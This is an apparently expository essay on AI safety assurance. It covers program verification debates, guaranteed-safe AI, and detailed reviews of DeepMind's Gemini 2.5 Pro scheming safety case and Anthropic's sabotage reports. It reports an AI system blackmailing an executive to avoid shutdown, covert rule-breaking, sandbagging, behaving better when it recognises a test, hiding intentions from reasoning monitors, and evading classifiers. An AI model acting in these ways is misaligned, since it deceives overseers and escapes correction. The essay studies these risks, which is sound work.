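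The record of commercial aircraft supports him. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. They trace all the failures to the earlier step of checking that the requirements were right, or to work that supports this step, such as hazard analysis. This also means that the aircraft industry has learned to verify software reliably, though mostly with code reviews and tests, and with very little formal proof.

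The computer scientist Peter Ladkin thinks Smith exaggerates how badly models fit. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin 1996) distinguishes a small-scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel from the number of oranges in a bowl. The small aeroplane is a separate object that shares some properties with the real one. A count of five oranges ignores their colour and taste, but it is exactly true of the bowl. A specification can be exact in the same way if it concerns only such features, as it can for a chip that does arithmetic. Ladkin agrees that a system that controls a patient's drugs needs a simplified stand-in for the patient's body, and that Smith's doubts apply to it. Most safety claims about AI systems are like those about the drug system, because they concern what people will do with an answer or what an action will lead to.

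### Can anyone prove that a program will work?

The argument about proof grew fiercer when the philosopher James Fetzer claimed in *Program Verification* (1988) that a fully reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm, such as a method for sorting a list, is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program, as Fetzer uses the word, causes a physical machine to do something, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.

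He was attacking Tony Hoare, a founder of computer science, who had written that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. Barwise quoted this sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and a reader complained that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Those words make Hoare's claim conditional on facts about the machine that the program's text does not contain. Hoare also wrote, in a passage that *Philosophy of Computer Science* reproduces, that after proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He had therefore already made an exception for broken chips, but not for events outside the computer, such as a moonrise.

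Ten verification researchers sent the journal an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that their field had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that he did not consider verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform. He wrote that conclusive proofs are possible for abstract objects, but only inconclusive ones for physical systems. By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about what verification researchers had claimed. The journal's editor ended the exchange by announcing a special section on the subject, which John Rushby was organising.

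The more careful replies treated verification as applied mathematics. Jon Barwise, a logician, wrote that a proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of a computer, and that people commit the "Fallacy of Identification" when they forget the difference between the model and the computer. He did not think this made such proofs worthless, since an astronomer can't prove where a planet will be either, but has good reason to trust the calculation. Models of computers are better than most, because people built the computers and understand them, but models of users and surroundings are much worse. Barwise considered a user's beliefs, desires and abilities far harder to model than the solar system.

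In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, calls for two specifications for a program that controls landings at an airport. The first covers the program's inputs and outputs. For example, the program clears an aeroplane to land only after its sensors report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question. The second specification is that the aeroplanes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots and the absence of aeroplanes that aren't using the system. Someone with a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes could prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the second, but the proof would be only as reliable as the theory.

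Ladkin keeps the proof rigorous by making the doubtful part a condition. If nobody can prove that the pilots will obey, the engineers can still prove that if the pilots follow their instructions, the aeroplanes will stay apart. They can treat the hardware in the same way. These conditions are the added premises that deductivists ask for. The engineers still have to find out how often pilots disobey. Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that people who verify a secure system usually assume that nobody can break the encryption, and that they have to deal with every such assumption somehow, though not necessarily by proof.

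Some later replies to Fetzer are about terminology. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "code" for what runs on a machine and "program" for the mathematical object, and argues that the claim of impossibility depends on confusing the two. E. G. Daylight, however, complains that verification researchers still say "program" when they mean some other representation of it. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues more briefly that every running program provably meets a specification that is true whatever happens, such as "the alarm either sounds or doesn't". This refutes the claim that nobody can prove anything about a running program, but only with a specification too weak to be useful.

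### Guaranteed-safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should prove AI systems safe. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
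- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Smith's example of a system that gives patients drugs shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a neural network chooses a dose every hour. In the world model, the patient's body removes 20 per cent of the drug each hour, and a dose of u raises the concentration by u milligrams per litre. If x is the concentration now, the concentration an hour later is:

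x′ = 0.8x + u

The safety specification is that the concentration must never exceed 10. Nobody understands the network well enough to prove anything about the doses it will choose, so the engineers add a guard, a small program that reduces any dose above 2 to exactly 2. The proof has two steps:

1. The patient starts with none of the drug, so the concentration is at most 10 at the start.
2. If it is at most 10 now, then an hour later it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10.

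The concentration therefore never exceeds 10, whatever the network does. This guarantee covers every possible sequence of doses, which no number of tests could do.

Suppose a patient with damaged kidneys removes only 10 per cent of the drug each hour. If the network asks for the largest dose every time, the concentration passes 10 after seven hours and approaches 20. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the patient removes 20 per cent each hour.

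The engineers can repair this by widening the world model to include everyone who removes at least 10 per cent of the drug. The guard then has to limit each dose to 1, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. But a patient with healthy kidneys who starts with none of the drug can then never get above a concentration of 5. If pain relief requires 8, the system is safe but useless for most patients. Someone who knows enough about kidneys therefore has to decide which patients the model should cover.

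Written as a safety case, the argument is:

1. In the world model, the guarded system always satisfies the specification.
2. The world model allows for everything that could happen to these patients and would affect their drug concentration.
3. A patient whose concentration never exceeds 10 is safe from an overdose.
4. Therefore, these patients are safe from an overdose.

The verifier proves only premise 1. The engineers need medical evidence for premise 2, just as anyone else who relies on a model needs evidence that the model is right. If a probabilistic world model gives a one-in-a-million chance of an overdose, the engineers still need evidence that its probabilities are right.

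Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the proposal for leaving out most of safety engineering. They list eight steps that engineers go through for a system such as an autopilot, and find that guaranteed-safe AI covers three:

| Step | What the engineers do | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the environment | World model |
| 2 | Say what the system must do | |
| 3 | Look for hazards | |
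| 4 | Write safety requirements | Safety specification |
| 5 | Check that these requirements deal with every hazard | |
| 6 | Specify how the system will work | |
| 7 | Verify that the system meets its requirements | Verifier |
| 8 | Put everything together in an assurance case | |

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the other steps may be implicit, but they consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important and the most likely to go wrong. In the drug example, someone doing step 3 would ask who might clear the drug slowly, and what happens if a nurse gives a patient an extra dose by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer the proposal to the company and government safety frameworks they examined, which relied on weak methods such as red-teaming. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can answer, as Rushby does about stated premises, that a doctor who reads "20 per cent" in the world model can object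 to it straight away.

The networks that researchers have verified so far are far simpler than a chatbot. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a method called Reluplex and used it on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, and the researchers could state exactly what advice it should give in a given situation, such as when another aircraft was far away and slow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, note that such methods do not work on the networks that matter most for AI assurance, which are much larger and also lack formal specifications. Faster computers may help with the size, but they won't provide a formal specification of "harmful answer".

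### Making the thing fit the model

The computer scientist Edward Lee argues in *Plato and the Nerd* (2017) that scientists and engineers use models in opposite directions. A scientist looks for a model that fits an existing thing, such as a planet, while an engineer tries to make a thing that fits a model, such as a chip that matches a circuit diagram. If the two don't match, the scientist's model is wrong, but the engineer throws away the chip.

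The simple pendulum formula is inaccurate for a swing of 20 degrees. It is easier for a clockmaker to reduce the swing than to find a better formula. If the pendulum swings only 3 degrees to each side, the simple formula is wrong by about 15 seconds a day, and the clockmaker can then adjust the pendulum's length to correct the error. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same approach for critical systems. Engineers can design a system so that they can model it, or restrict its surroundings until a simple model is good enough.

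Lee's contrast weakens Smith's argument as it applies to conventional engineering. Smith writes as if the world were fixed and models could only approximate it. But computers behave almost exactly like their mathematical models because thousands of engineers have worked to make them do so. In such cases, the premise that the system fits the model can be very well supported, and deduction from the model is useful.

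A trained network fits the engineer's description in some ways. The software that runs it multiplies and adds numbers according to an exact design, and engineers could verify that it does so correctly. Developers also train the network towards a goal, and if it fails their tests they train it again. But they want to know whether it will lie to its users or help someone make a weapon, and they have no design from which to work that out. They have to study the finished network as a scientist studies an animal, by testing it and trying to understand how it works inside.

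Developers can design a simpler system around the trained network. The guard on the drug doses works because the engineers designed it to fit a model they could reason about. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they monitor a reactor through a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow, and shut it down if one leaves the safe range, without modelling every detail of the core.

### Two perspectives on assurance

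Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. In this view, people who build or evaluate a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They can't understand a large neural network that well, and tests cover only a tiny part of what it might encounter. So they should treat the network as a part that might do anything, and get their assurance from guards and several layers of protection. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers can get some assurance from the network itself if they train, analyse, test or restrict it in suitable ways. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and describe a range of positions between them.

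Their main example is a self-driving car. An automatic emergency brake can rely on a radar and a simple model of how the car moves. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as avoiding collisions with whatever is ahead on a highway at less than 80 miles per hour. But it may brake hard unnecessarily, causing the car behind to hit the self-driving car. If a cardboard box is on the road, the main driving system may recognise it and plan to drive over it, while the emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second AI system between the two, which detects the object earlier and changes lanes as a precaution. Nobody has to prove that this system is safe, because it only has to reduce how often the emergency brake is needed.

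*Models are Central to AI Assurance* is mostly about the predictive models inside AI systems, such as a car's picture of the road and the vehicles on it. A guard that uses this picture to check whether a manoeuvre is safe will approve a collision if the picture is missing a cyclist. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to assure the picture itself or give the guard a simpler one of its own. This is compatible with the view that a safety case should be a deductive argument, because the accuracy of the car's picture can be one of the premises.

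Guards are harder to design for a chatbot because its developers don't know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby think that developers can guard it weakly against breaches of law or ethics, and more strongly in special cases, for example by using a separate program to prove that the code it writes is correct. They also say that language models are unpredictable because they have no explicit model of the world, though they allow that implicit ones may emerge in training. The case for guards doesn't depend on whether they are right, because even a network with an excellent model of the world could be impossible for its developers to understand.

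Simon Burton, a safety researcher who has worked on automated driving, wrote *Mind the Gaps* (2020) with Ibrahim Habli and other colleagues. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit requirements from which engineers build it. They give three reasons why the gap is wide for autonomous systems: the surroundings are complex and unpredictable, the systems are too, and people hand over decisions they used to make.

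Machine learning is attractive for tasks where this gap is hard to close. Nobody can write down a rule that separates every image of a pedestrian from every image without one, so developers train a network on labelled photographs. The photographs serve as an incomplete specification. If they include no one in a wheelchair, the network may learn to ignore people in wheelchairs, even though nobody decided that this was acceptable. Engineers can add and test a requirement such as "the network must detect at least 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians", but they then also have to specify the weather, roads and groups of people for which the rate must hold, and show that the test photographs represent those conditions. A network could meet the overall requirement and still miss every child in a wheelchair, if there are few enough of them.

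A deductivist then needs premises about data as well as premises about hazards and requirements. A modeller would say that the photographs are themselves a model of the road. Either way, the engineers need to look for the kinds of people and situations missing from the photographs, because a high average score won't reveal them.

### Systems that can tell when someone is testing them

Software can behave differently under test than in real use. In 2015, regulators exposed a program in Volkswagen's diesel cars that engineers had deliberately written to reduce emissions during official tests. An AI system may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, since test questions often look artificial.

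In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI systems can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked AI systems to classify them. They scored the answers by the chance that a randomly chosen test would be rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and AI systems did better on transcripts of an AI system using tools to carry out a task than on ordinary conversations.

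This experiment shows that AI systems can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they consider whether they are being tested unprompted, or that they behave differently as a result. Anthropic examined behaviour in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The researchers told it to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs in which it said it was being tested.

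All the runs were tests, so the difference can't come from the situation. It may come from the system's belief about the situation, but a system already reasoning towards blackmail might also be more inclined to write that the situation is real. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI systems to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the systems' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness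 of a test made covert actions rarer and lack of awareness made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

An invented example shows how far tests could underestimate harmful behaviour. Suppose an AI system behaves harmfully in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real use for a test, it will behave harmfully in 1 per cent of tests and 4.5 per cent of real use.

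- In tests, the rate of harmful behaviour is 20 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent.
- In real use, it is 90 per cent of 5 per cent, or 4.5 per cent.

If a later version recognises 99 per cent of tests and is otherwise the same, the developers would see the rate in tests improve twentyfold, to 0.05 per cent, but the rate in real use would still be 4.5 per cent. Rushby would call this problem noetic, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

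A modeller could try to correct the test result by dividing the 1 per cent by the 20 per cent of tests that the system failed to recognise, which gives the 5 per cent. But this needs a good estimate of how often the system recognises a test, and errors in that estimate matter most when recognition is nearly perfect. If the system recognises 99 per cent of tests and the developers believe it recognises 98 per cent, their corrected figure will be half of what it should be. A deductivist needs the premise that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests, and the experiment by Schoen and colleagues is evidence against that premise for the systems they studied.

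Developers can make tests harder for the system to recognise, for example by building them from records of real use, and they can monitor the system after release. They can also use protections that work however the system behaves. The guard that limits drug doses cuts an excessive dose to the same amount whether or not the network detects that there is no patient.

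## A published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's general-purpose AI systems, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers call a system with such goals misaligned. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to do severe harm if it were misaligned. They did not try to show that it wasn't misaligned, which would have been much harder. In April 2026 a team of outside reviewers published a detailed criticism of the case, so both views of safety cases can be applied to a real example.

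### The argument

The main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In this deployment, a misaligned AI system could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Phuong and colleagues say situational awareness includes knowing facts about AI systems and the deployment, using those facts to achieve something, and looking for more of them.

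The argument is valid. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were misaligned and could cause severe harm, it would have both abilities by premise 1. But by premise 2 it lacks at least one, so it cannot be misaligned and able to cause severe harm. In symbols, with H for "could cause severe harm", S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the premises are H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, and the conclusion is ¬H.

Phuong and colleagues tested for both stealth and situational awareness, and premise 2 is still true if they are wrong about one of them. But this only helps if premise 1 is true. If an AI system could do severe harm without stealth, it would not matter that Gemini 2.5 Pro is bad at hiding, and the whole case would depend on the tests of situational awareness.

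Phuong and colleagues use an analogy to support the part of premise 1 about stealth. Companies oversee their employees, and this has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. To succeed under similar oversight, an AI system would therefore have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. They support the part about situational awareness by appealing to a consensus among experts, and they support premise 2 with tests.

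### The sixteen tests

Five of the tests are about stealth:

- Covering tracks: the system has to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces.
- Evading a classifier: it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program does not catch it.
- Strategic rule-breaking: it has to break rules covertly in a long task that also requires planning.
- Oversight patterns: it has to deal with the way people are overseeing it.
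- Decision sabotage: it has to steer a person towards a bad decision without the person noticing.

The other eleven are about situational awareness. In most of them, the system works as an agent on a Linux computer. Nine require the system to realise that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. The remaining two require it to repair a broken tool or find information in logs.

Phuong and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the tests of situational awareness. They had only a few human scores, which they said readers should take "with a pinch of salt", and they called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

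### The reviewers and their method

The review is by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's deductivist method, Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield is one of the review's authors. The team went through these steps:

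1. They studied the method, then read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts.
2. They examined the purpose and scope of the case and checked its logic.
3. They built a model of the system that the case was supposed to cover.
4. They worked out ways in which an AI system used inside Google could cause severe harm.
5. They looked for counterexamples, read the works that Phuong and colleagues had cited, and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.
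6. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, because developers tend to look for evidence that it is. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it only as research. Some of their complaints, such as that it had no hazard log, would be unfair to a research paper. They thought the paper explained its argument and its weaknesses unusually clearly for the industry.

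DeepMind took little part in the review. Before the project began, Phuong explained what the top claim meant, and the company later had a chance to comment on a draft. The review includes no reply from DeepMind to its objections. The closest thing to a reply is in the original paper, where Phuong and colleagues listed many of the same weaknesses, called them important, and said they still expected the case to hold in the near future.

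### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Two software failures are counterexamples to the claim that only the most skilled employees can get severe harm past a company's oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost the United Kingdom alone at least $2 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything. The damage happened because the usual checks did not stop an ordinary change to a powerful system.

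The Knight Capital example does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Phuong and colleagues had not defined the term, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

DeepMind could also answer that both incidents were accidents and that its case is about scheming. This is partly right. A saboteur has to find a change that will do great damage and still pass the checks, while an accident only has to happen once among many thousands of harmless changes. So the CrowdStrike outage doesn't show how much stealth a saboteur would need. But it refutes the claim in DeepMind's diagram that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", which has no exception for accidents or even for the most skilled people.

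The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, without giving details. It lost almost €5 billion in 2008 after a trader hid enormous unauthorised bets. This is a better counterexample than the other two because the trader acted deliberately and the loss was well above $1 billion. DeepMind could still reply that he must have been exceptionally good at hiding what he was doing.

If stealth isn't necessary, the argument could still rely on situational awareness, but the reviewers object to this part of premise 1 too. An AI system may not need to work out where it is or what it can do if its instructions already contain that information, or if someone has given it an account with far too many permissions. Phuong and colleagues cite two works for the expert consensus. One supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness but doesn't specify how much.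 The other also describes failures that require none, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets an AI coding assistant change the settings of a cloud service. The change passes the automatic tests, and a colleague approves it without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. When traffic rises, the service fails for payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The assistant could cause this without stealth, situational awareness or misalignment. The scenario is outside a case about scheming, but Phuong and colleagues worded their top claim to cover severe harm of any kind. The reviewers understood that Phuong and colleagues chose this wording because they expected oversight to prevent such harm.

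The case also mixes two kinds of argument, because premise 1 depends on oversight. Its name and tests suggest an inability argument, that the system could not do severe harm in any realistic setting. But the system needs top human-level stealth only because people are watching it, so the case is partly a control argument. Some reviewers noticed this when they first read the case, though the team did not develop the point.

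### One part out of eleven

Phuong and colleagues wrote that their case applied to "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android and Google Cloud. They also could not tell which teams would use the system, what it could access, or who could stop it.

It was just as unclear which system the case was about. The tests mostly examined the trained network with a simple setup around it. A deployed system also has software that breaks a job into steps, a memory, and tools for running code. The reviewers drew up a model of such a system with eleven components:

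| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| People | The person who sets the task; the person who reviews the work |
| Coordination | The software that plans the steps; the software that assembles instructions and background information; the memory |
| Network | The trained network |
| Controls | Access rules; safety monitors; logs; procedures for emergencies |
| Tools | The software through which the network runs code and uses other programs |

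According to the reviewers, DeepMind tested only the trained network. The other components can make the system more capable than it was in the tests. For example, a system with a memory can gather facts about its deployment over many sessions, even if each session reveals little. The planning software can combine steps that each look harmless, such as reading a file or changing a setting, into a sequence that does damage without any single step triggering a monitor. Single-session tests without these components would miss both possibilities.

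The other components can also make a system safer. Monitors and access rules may stop actions that the network would otherwise take. The reviewers show that nobody can tell from this safety case whether the complete system would be more dangerous than the network in the tests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro itself was also changing. Google's model card, a document that describes an AI system and its test results, distinguishes two versions, 03-25 and 05-06. Barrett and colleagues found that the card reports DeepMind's dangerous capability checks for the 03-25 version. Phuong and colleagues expected their safety case to cover immediate successors for four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. Google also had good commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that Phuong and colleagues said the model lacked. An assistant that remembers where it works and plans ahead is more useful, but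 it also has more situational awareness.

### What the tests support

To weigh the test results, two of the reviewers asked whether each result was more to be expected if a claim was true than if it was false. They gave their answers in words instead of numbers:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on these tests | Moderate |
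| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A system that fails the situational awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails these tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence is better for what the system did in the tests than for what it could do inside Google. If the system fails to hide its actions in a test, it may be incapable of stealth, or it may need memory and better tools to be stealthy. The test result does little to distinguish between these explanations.

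The reviewers thought that only two of the stealth tests, covering tracks and evading a classifier, provided much evidence about stealth. A system could fail the test of strategic rule-breaking simply because it plans badly. The decision sabotage test measures persuasion as much as concealment, and by the reviewers' reading, current AI systems swayed people's decisions without detection in 35 to 56 per cent of attempts. The reviewers are not quite consistent about this test and the one on oversight patterns. In one appendix they treat both as providing little evidence about stealth, and in another they count both as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

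They also thought that the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three, because nine of them depend on noticing that a configuration file needs changing. A system may fail all nine because of a single weakness, which may be a lack of persistence or skill with tools rather than awareness.

Tests of inability also depend on the system trying. A system that does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, looks the same as one that can't do better. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this problem but took no measures against it, according to Barrett and colleagues, who consider the case circular here. It assumes that the system lacks the awareness needed to fool the tests, which the tests are supposed to establish. DeepMind could plausibly reply that sandbagging undetected takes considerable skill, but the evidence that the system lacked this skill would again come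 from tests it might be sandbagging. The inability arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe deal with this better, because the developers train the system to succeed at the tasks before they conclude that it can't.

The three counter-cases bring these objections together:

- The test results cannot justify the claim that the system lacks stealth and situational awareness. Any one of six problems, including sandbagging and the narrow range of tests, would be enough to undermine it if the problem was serious enough.
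- Human oversight may not work as well for AI systems as for employees. They work faster, produce more than people can read, and may all have the same fault because they run on copies of the same network. People also come to trust them and check less.
- Tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the company. DeepMind would also have to show that it controls changes to the system, protects its testing software, and has managers who would put safety before commercial pressure.

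If engineers use AI systems to write the monitors and tests for later AI systems, a misaligned system could weaken the checks on its successors. The last two counter-cases include this possibility, which makes the comparison with employees look even weaker. The reviewers thought it had low to moderate plausibility at the time, but expected it to become more likely.

### Logic, definitions and representations

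The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt, and marked ten as already noted by DeepMind. The reviewers did not sort the defeaters into the rows of this table, and a few could go in more than one.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | The reasoning is about scheming, but the conclusion covers all severe harm. |
| Definition | 1 | The pass threshold for situational awareness was an arbitrary choice. |
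| Representation of the deployment and of how harm arises | 10 | AI systems may act too fast for people to oversee them. |
| Representation of the system and its abilities in the tests | 7 | The tests leave out the tools and software that the deployed system would use. |
| None of these | 1 | The cited works do not show the expert consensus. |

The table understates how common imprecise definitions are, because the reviewers criticise most of them elsewhere. Phuong and colleagues had not precisely defined "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". Readers can't check whether the tests would detect basic situational awareness without knowing how much awareness counts as basic.

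The argument has one logical fault, which depends on how we read premise 1. The premise may well be true if it means that a system needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, but then the conclusion about all severe harm doesn't follow. The conclusion does follow if the premise means that a system needs both to cause any severe harm, but then the premise is false. DeepMind could fix this by adding "by scheming" to the conclusion.

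The reviewers also criticise the use of "at least one" in premise 2, because guidance on safety cases discourages arguments that rest on either of two claims. The step is still valid. Their examples of systems that do harm with only one of the two abilities count against premise 1. If either ability alone might be enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both. That argument would also be valid, but it would fail if either set of tests was misleading.

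### What each view makes of the result

A deductivist can say that the review shows the method working. The reasoning in the main argument was good, so anyone who doubted the conclusion had to doubt a premise, and the reviewers found premises to doubt. To get from "Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the tests" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need inside Google", DeepMind would have to add premises like these:

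1. The system tried as hard as it could in the tests.
2. The tests cover the kinds of stealth and situational awareness that it would need inside Google.
3. The memory, tools and instructions in the deployed system do not give it abilities that it lacked in the tests.

Each premise turns one of the reviewers' complaints about the tests into a statement that DeepMind would have to defend. If DeepMind can't find evidence for the third premise, it can narrow its claim to the network without a memory or tools, although this may not be a system anyone wants to use.

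A modeller would describe the same faults differently. Phuong and colleagues represented the deployed system by a network in a simple test setup, real sabotage by 16 tasks, and oversight of AI systems by oversight of employees. The comparison with employees is reasonable in some respects, since both may submit code for a colleague to review, but it is poor for speed and numbers, which affect how well a reviewer can keep up. A modeller needs to know what these representations are for before judging whether they are good enough. They may be good enough for a paper that introduces new tests, but they would not be for a decision to connect the system to Google's cloud infrastructure. The reviewers could not find out which purpose DeepMind intended.

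Most of the faults on the list concern how Phuong and colleagues represented the system and its use, yet the reviewers found them with a deductivist method. This partly supports both sides. By checking the logic, the reviewers learned which claims the conclusion depended on, so they knew that a counterexample about stealth would matter. But they could not learn from the logic that a deployed system has a memory, or that a company might check AI-written code less carefully than its employees' code. They found such things by making their own model of the system and listing ways it could do harm, both of which Assurance 2.0 allows. A modeller could have taken the same steps without believing that a safety case should be deductive.

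The review also can't show how much the method contributed. The reviewers examined only one case, no second team tried a different method on it, and one of the method's inventors was involved. They report that many of their later findings were already among the doubts they wrote down on first reading, at least when they combined everyone's notes. The members who knew most about AI, its evaluation and safety engineering noticed more. However, the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before.

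### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from published documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had far more access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, which is the risk that an AI system's misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed systems was very low but not fully negligible.

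METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with that conclusion and gives a good example of what reviewers can learn when they have access to the developer. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning that the system writes down before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training has penalised the system for writing about bad intentions, it may have learned to leave them out, and their absence is then weak evidence that it has none. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders with only the published report could have suspected the problem but could not have confirmed it.

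METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from a later system, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. However, it finds significant problems with the analysis behind that conclusion. The system might have recognised that Anthropic's alignment tests were tests. Anthropic had also relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the system's abilities were limited. Five of them had at first said that the system could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to be able to within three months. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so.

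METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed with this conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the system's release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that the system had automated any key field. A deductivist would say that this evidence belongs in the safety case, where reviewers can challenge it, while a modeller would welcome it as a way to compare Anthropic's picture of the system with the system in use.

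As conditions of access, METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of the sabotage review of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point. METR wants Anthropic to be able to remove only confidential information from future reviews.

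## How doubt adds up in each view

The outside reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case rated the support for its claims in words such as "weak" and "moderate". Someone deciding whether to release an AI system may instead want the probability that the safety claim is true. A deductivist can start from the probabilities of the premises and work out how much doubt they leave about the conclusion. A modeller can build a statistical model of the tests and estimate how often the system will fail.

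### Adams's theorem

A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion if all its premises are true, but its conclusion can be very improbable if each premise is only probable. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement "ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9 per cent probable, and so is the same statement about every other ticket. Together, these 1,000 statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

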